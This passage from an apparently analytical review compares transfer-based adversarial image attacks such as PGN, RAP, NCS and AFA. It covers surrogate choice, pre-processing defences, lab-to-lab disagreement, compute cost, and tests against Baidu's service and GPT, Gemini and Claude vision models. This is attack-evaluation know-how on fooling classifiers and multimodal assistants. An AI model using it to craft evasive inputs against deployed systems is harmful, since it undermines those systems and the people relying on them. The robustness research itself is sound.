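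PGN examples transfer better from ViT-B/16 to Inception-v3 than in the reverse direction, with success rates of 79.8% and 50.7%. Transformer surrogates do better than Inception-v3 even against the three adversarially trained Inception models, where PGN averages 69% from ViT-B/16, 70% from Swin-T and 59% from Inception-v3. An attacker therefore can't assume that the best surrogate comes from the target's own family.

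The choice of surrogate also affects how much better PGN is than RAP. The table averages Zhang and colleagues' success rates, in per cent, over ResNet-101, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19:

| Surrogate | RAP | PGN | PGN's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 76.2 | 85.4 | 9.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 1.4 |
| Swin-T | 71.6 | 90.9 | 19.3 |

PGN's lead is 14 times as large with one transformer surrogate as with the other, even though the three targets are the same. A lead measured on a single surrogate is therefore weak evidence of the lead on another.

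### Defences that alter the picture

Many defences change the picture before the classifier receives it. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, which rounds pixel values to fewer levels, discard fine detail. Another defence randomly resizes and pads the picture. ComDefend, HGD and NRP are networks trained to remove adversarial noise. Randomised smoothing instead classifies many noisy copies of the picture and takes a majority vote.

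The shifted-surface argument fits these defences unusually well, because they really do move the picture a short distance. An example on a flat maximum should survive the move. Three teams tested RAP and PGN against such defences, and each cell gives RAP's success rate and then PGN's, in per cent:

| Defence | Ge and colleagues, three surrogates together | Zhang and colleagues, Inception-v3 | Qiu and colleagues, Inception-v3 |
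|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 88.1 / 91.3 | 61.2 / 81.4 | – |
| Bit-depth reduction | 54.6 / 72.1 | 71.4 / 83.5 | – |
| Random resizing and padding | 73.1 / 83.6 | 77.4 / 86.0 | – |
| ComDefend | 89.5 / 93.7 | 55.7 / 77.9 | – |
| HGD | 72.3 / 82.5 | 2.2 / 39.0 | 30.6 / 70.6 |
| NRP | 49.6 / 51.3 | 57.1 / 72.0 | 27.5 / 59.8 |
| Randomised smoothing | 41.7 / 45.2 | 25.2 / 42.2 | 71.4 / 59.6 |

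PGN beats RAP in 16 of the 17 comparisons. The exception is randomised smoothing in Qiu and colleagues' tests, where PGN trails RAP and EMI-FGSM by about 12 points. This is unexpected, because PGN computes its gradients on noisy images and should suit a classifier that adds noise.

The teams may not have run the same versions of these defences. Zhang and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues both made PGN examples on Inception-v3 with the same radius and number of samples, but their success rates against HGD are 39.0% and 70.6%. The papers also use the abbreviation "FD" for two different defences. In the PGN paper it refers to feature distillation, a method based on JPEG compression, and in the other two to feature denoising inside the network. (The PGN paper also lists 80.7% for NI-FGSM against randomised smoothing, which would far exceed PGN's 45.2%. The printed average fits only if the figure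 is 30.7%.)

Zhang and colleagues' results from ResNet-50 seem to test the shifted-surface argument more cleanly. PGN examples made on this model succeed 98.0% of the time against JPEG compression and 98.7% against bit-depth reduction. Rates this high suggest that the classifier behind both defences is ResNet-50 itself, so that the filter is the only difference between surrogate and target. GI-MI fools the unprotected ResNet-50 every time, but its success falls to 81.7% behind JPEG compression, and RAP's falls to 89.2%. PGN's examples do work better after a small shift, but NCS reaches 98.5% without a gradient penalty, so the penalty isn't necessary for this.

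### Adding input transformations and more surrogates

PGN changes how an attack computes its gradient, so an attacker can combine it with methods that alter the picture first. Ge and colleagues tried five of these: random resizing and padding (DIM), gradient smoothing (TIM), averaging over copies with scaled-down pixel values (SIM), blending in parts of other pictures (Admix), and altering the picture's frequencies (SSA). They compare each transformation with and without PGN, and the gains are large. To find out what the transformation adds to PGN, the combination has to be compared with PGN alone. Average success rates from Inception-v3, without the surrogate, are in per cent:

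| Transformation | Without PGN, all six targets | With PGN, all six targets | With PGN, normally trained | With PGN, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.8 | 87.1 | 58.5 |
| DIM | 47.0 | 81.4 | 90.9 | 71.9 |
| TIM | 37.9 | 78.0 | 82.2 | 73.7 |
| SIM | 50.0 | 79.8 | 89.2 | 70.3 |
| Admix | 55.2 | 80.9 | 90.3 | 71.4 |
| SSA | 66.7 | 74.4 | 87.5 | 61.4 |

Adding transformations to PGN helps most on adversarially trained models, where four of the five add 12 to 15 points. TIM adds the most there but lowers PGN's score by 5 points on normally trained models. SSA is the best transformation on its own and adds the least to PGN, which suggests that the two do much the same thing. SSA alone and PGN alone are only 6 points apart, so a paper that compares PGN only with other gradient-based attacks leaves out one of PGN's closest competitors.

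Ge and colleagues found a similar overlap with the Skip Gradient Method, which relies more on gradients from a ResNet's skip connections. It raised the average success rate of MI-FGSM attacks crafted on ResNet-18 from 47.0% to 54.8%, but raised PGN's only from 67.3% to 68.6%.

Input transformations can also improve attacks that don't use a gradient penalty, so compatibility with them is not a special advantage of penalties. In tests by Niu and colleagues, adding either DIM or SIM to GGS, their guided-sampling attack, raised its average success rate from 82.1% to 90.1% across nine models, including the ResNet-50 surrogate.

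Using several surrogates together also helps PGN most against adversarially trained models. When Ge and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2 together, PGN's average success rate on the three adversarially trained targets was 84.7%, compared with 66.3% for RAP. On the two normally trained ResNets, PGN, RAP and EMI-FGSM all scored between 92% and 95%, so those targets are too easy to separate the attacks. PGN's 84.7% is 26 points higher than with Inception-v3 alone, but only 14 points higher than with Inception-ResNet-v2 alone, so almost half of the 26-point gain could come from including a better surrogate.

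### Where laboratories disagree

PGN's success rate from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 is 90.6% in the original paper, 90.6% in Qiu and colleagues' tests and 90.5% in Zhang and colleagues'. RAP's results vary much more, as the comparison with NHTR and AFA showed, and tests by two more teams help to narrow down the cause. The table gives success rates from Inception-v3 to its adversarially trained version (ens3), in per cent:

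| Attack | Ge and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Niu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 22.6 | – | – | 34.3 |
| EMI-FGSM | 33.0 | 33.5 | – | – |
| RAP | 56.9 | 16.3 | 17.0 | 44.1 |
| NCS | – | 71.1 | 53.7 | – |
| PGN | 64.6 | 65.0 | 64.4 | 65.9 |

The first three teams almost certainly used the same target model, because PGN's results agree to within 1.5 points and EMI-FGSM's agree wherever two teams report them. RAP's range of 40 points must therefore come from differences in how they ran RAP.

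The stated settings don't explain the difference between the RAP results. Ge et al. and Zhang et al. both list 400 steps, a late start after 100, ten inner steps and a search region of 16/255. Zhang et al. added momentum to RAP, but Qiu et al. report almost the same low result without mentioning it. The cause is probably something in the code that the papers don't describe. The NHTR paper reports 54.3%, which is close to the higher figure, so both the low and high results appear in more than one paper.

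This disagreement changes the rankings. RAP beats EMI-FGSM on this target by 24 points in Ge and colleagues' results but loses by 17 in Qiu and colleagues'. PGN beats RAP in all four sets of tests, by 8 to 49 points.

NCS is even less stable, because its ranking against PGN reverses. Qiu and colleagues report that NCS beats PGN on this target by 6 points, while Zhang and colleagues report that it loses by 11, although both papers state the same radius, number of samples and weights. On Inception-v4, NCS drops from 91.2% to 82.5% between the two papers. Each paper's own attack ranks first in its main tests, and a team has more reason to get the best results from its own attack than from a competitor's.

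PGN's results also differ between papers, particularly on newer architectures. From Inception-v3, its success rate on a model labelled ViT is 44.7% in Ge and colleagues' tests, 50.7% in Zhang and colleagues' and 23.2% in Niu and colleagues'. On ResNet-50, its success rate is 86.2% in Qiu and colleagues' tests, 85.6% in Zhang and colleagues' and 56.0% in Niu and colleagues'. RAP's success rate on ResNet-50 drops by a similar amount, from 81–85% to 58.0%, so this time the target model has probably changed. Architectures such as ResNet-50 have several publicly available sets of trained weights, some of them much harder to fool than others.

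On Niu and colleagues' version of ResNet-50, RAP even beats PGN by 2 points. A paper should therefore identify each target's exact weights as well as its architecture.

### What each attack costs

Almost all of an attack's computing time goes into gradients, so the number of gradients per picture is a fair first measure of its cost. The table counts them from the stated settings and adds the success rates, in per cent, from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4:

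| Attack | Gradients per picture | Success on Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 51.0 |
| EMI-FGSM | 10 × 11 = 110 | 80.7–82.5 |
| NCS | 10 × 20 = 200 | 82.5–91.2 |
| VMI-FGSM | 10 × 21 = 210 | 74.8–75.2 |
| PGN | 10 × 20 × 2 = 400 | 90.5–90.6 |
| AFA | 10 × 20 × 4 = 800 | 95.2 |
| RAP | 2,800 or 3,400 | 74.2–84.5 |

(RAP runs 100 plain steps and then 300 steps with a search. The PGN paper gives the length of that search as ten inner steps in one place and eight in another.)

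RAP needs by far the most computation and is never the best attack. EMI-FGSM gets about three quarters of PGN's gain over MI-FGSM on this target with little more than a quarter of the gradients. It does much worse on the adversarially trained model, where PGN's extra gradients help more.

Measured times agree with these counts. On an RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card from 2018, Ge and colleagues needed 29.85 seconds for a batch of ten pictures with PGN and 207.19 seconds with RAP. The ratio is 6.9, close to the 7.0 expected from the gradient counts if RAP's search takes eight steps. At these speeds, the usual 1,000 pictures would take about 50 minutes with PGN and almost six hours with RAP.

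Zhang and colleagues measured average times on a newer card. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, AFA took 2.43 seconds, compared with 0.62 seconds for MI-FGSM with twenty random samples. This ratio is again close to the four-to-one ratio of gradients computed. AFA's time also depends on the surrogate, rising to 5.18 seconds on ViT-B/16. Its extra gradients need little additional memory (184 MB instead of 170 MB on Inception-v3).

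These computing times matter more to researchers than to attackers. An attacker can make the picture in advance and needs only one that works, so three seconds per picture is no obstacle.

### Comparing attacks at equal cost

A fair comparison would give every attack the same budget, say 400 gradients per picture, with the number of steps, number of samples and radius tuned separately for each attack. MI-FGSM with forty random samples per step and no penalty is a better baseline for PGN than MI-FGSM run for 400 steps, which would be a poor test because more steps don't reliably improve transfer. The version with forty samples computes exactly as many gradients as PGN does with twenty pairs.

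Some attacks also need fewer gradients than their default settings use. PGN's transfer rises quickly only up to about 12 samples, which takes 240 gradients. AFA's levels off at about 13 samples and seven steps. Zhang and colleagues varied these two settings separately, but if both reductions work together, AFA would need 364 gradients, fewer than PGN's standard 400. AFA's lead of about 5 points might therefore hold when both attacks use the same number of gradients, although the published comparison gives AFA twice as many as PGN.

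An attack's running time depends on how many gradients it computes and how many of them can run in parallel. A graphics card with enough memory can process all twenty of PGN's samples at once. RAP's inner steps must run in sequence because each starts from the result of the last. GGS must also process its samples in sequence, because the gradient at one sample sets the direction of the next. On a large card, GGS could therefore take about as long as PGN for one picture, or even longer, although it computes half as many gradients.

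### Commercial models and common benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested their adversarial examples on Baidu's image-recognition service, which distinguishes over 100,000 categories. AFA's success rate was at least 5 percentage points higher than any other attack's. But the test used only 60 pictures, so 5 points is a difference of three pictures.

Niu and colleagues ran a larger test on vision-language models, which accept pictures and text and answer in text. They made examples on ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and ViT-B together and asked two GPT models, two Gemini models and one Claude model to classify them. The table gives the average share that the five models classified correctly, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

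| Attack | Correct (%) | Fall from unaltered pictures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | – |
| MI-FGSM | 74.7 | 4.5 |
| RAP | 65.5 | 13.6 |
| GRA | 58.5 | 20.7 |
| PGN | 56.8 | 22.4 |
| GGS | 47.5 | 31.6 |

PGN has five times the effect of MI-FGSM on models far larger than the surrogates and trained very differently. It leads GRA, which samples the neighbourhood without a penalty, by less than 2 points. PGN's effect also varies between models, with accuracy falling by 35 points on the smaller GPT model and by 16 on Gemini Pro. GPT-4o, the larger GPT model in the test, is now several generations old, and these results may not hold for its successors.

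PGN comes second to GGS in this test and in Niu and colleagues' untargeted tests from each of their three surrogates. It also usually comes second, behind AFA, in Zhang and colleagues' tests from Inception-v3. These results are better evidence for PGN than first place in its own paper, because the teams that reported them had no reason to favour it. However, each team was promoting a competing attack and chose which other attacks to include.

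The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues is closer to a neutral test, since it runs many attacks under one protocol. GNP does poorly in it, only slightly ahead of MI-FGSM and far behind GRA. The benchmark isn't fully independent of this line of research either, because Wang and Ge also co-wrote the PGN paper, but they had no such stake in GNP, which came from another team.
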